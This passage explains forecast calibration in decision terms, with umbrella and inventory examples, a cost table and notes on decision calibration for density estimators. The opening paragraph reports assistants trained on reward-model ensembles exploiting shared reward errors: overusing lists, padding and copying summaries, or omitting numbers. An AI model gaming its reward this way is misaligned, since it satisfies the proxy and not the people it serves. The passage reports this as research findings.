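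Some errors remained in every ensemble because all the members made them. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained an assistant to be helpful, about 50% of its answers were formatted as lists, up from 8% in the preference data. Summaries became twice as long and copied more of the original. When they rewarded factual accuracy instead, summaries became shorter and left out numbers. Subtracting the ensemble's standard deviation from its average score, much like the penalty in offline planning, generally made little difference. For example, if five models overrate lists by an average of about 1 point, with a standard deviation of 0.1, the penalised score still overrates them by about 0.9.

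*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that training on a growing ensemble leads to the behaviour that maximises the members' average reward, within the usual limit on how far the language model may change. If that average is biased, the resulting behaviour will be too. *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* (2024) tries to make the members more varied by using small add-on networks, which also need less computation than full copies.

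### When the error does not change the decision

A wrong probability does harm only if it leads to a different action. If the precaution against a loss of 1,000 costs 200, it is worth taking only when the probability of the loss is above 20%, so the stated 0.05% and the real 1.1% lead to the same choice. Malik and colleagues also acknowledge that an uncalibrated model can work well if it ranks the actions correctly.

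When a shop orders goods, the costs of ordering too much and too little determine which part of the demand distribution matters. If each unsold unit costs w, each unit of unmet demand costs s, and unsold goods spoil the same day, the best order is the amount that covers demand with probability s/(s + w). With equal costs this is the median, which does not depend on the width of a symmetric distribution. If unmet demand costs nine times as much per unit, the best order is the 90% point, and a distribution with 0.7 of the correct width gives orders that cover demand only 82% of the time. The supermarket experiment weighted both costs equally, so much of the gain probably came from correcting predictions that were too low. The width may also have mattered, since the goods could keep for more than a day.

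Several researchers have based measures of calibration on this. *Calibration Error for Decision Making* (2024) considers a forecaster who predicts a 40% chance of rain on days when it rains 20% of the time, and 60% on days when it rains 80% of the time. Suppose that both kinds of day are equally common, that getting wet costs 1, and that people carry an umbrella when the forecast probability of rain exceeds the cost of carrying one. The table gives the average cost per day for this forecaster and for one who always predicts 50%.

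| Cost of carrying an umbrella | Always 50% | 40% or 60% | Corrected to 20% or 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 0.7 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.45 |

People lose 0.05 a day to miscalibration if an umbrella costs 0.3 or 0.7, and nothing if it costs 0.5. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) calls this loss the calibration fixed decision loss. The calibration decision loss is the largest such loss over all decisions with payoffs in a fixed range. For umbrella decisions alone, the largest loss is about 0.1, which occurs when an umbrella costs just under 0.4 or just over 0.6.

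The table also shows that a perfectly calibrated forecaster is not always more useful than a miscalibrated one, which answers a question posed in *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?* (2025). The forecaster who always predicts 50% is perfectly calibrated but does worse when an umbrella costs 0.5. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (2025) explains that calibration guarantees that people can safely act on the forecasts as they stand, but not that the forecasts are the best possible.

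*Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (2021) proposes testing only for a stated set of decisions. A predictor is decision-calibrated for a set of loss functions if anyone with one of those loss functions can correctly calculate, from the predictions alone, the average loss their decisions will incur. The forecaster publishes the set, and users check whether it includes their own loss function.

Users of a neural density estimator could run a similar test. If they act when the probability of exceeding a limit is above 1%, they can collect simulated cases in which the network puts that probability at about 1% and count how often the quantity exceeds the limit. In 200 such cases, it should do so about 2 times if the network is calibrated, and about 10 times if the network's distributions are 0.7 times the correct width. This test is smaller than a full calibration test, but users have to repeat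 it if the limit changes. It also assumes that future cases resemble the test cases. A planner breaks this assumption by choosing its own cases, so its users have to test the actions it selects, as Lu and colleagues did by replaying them in the simulator.
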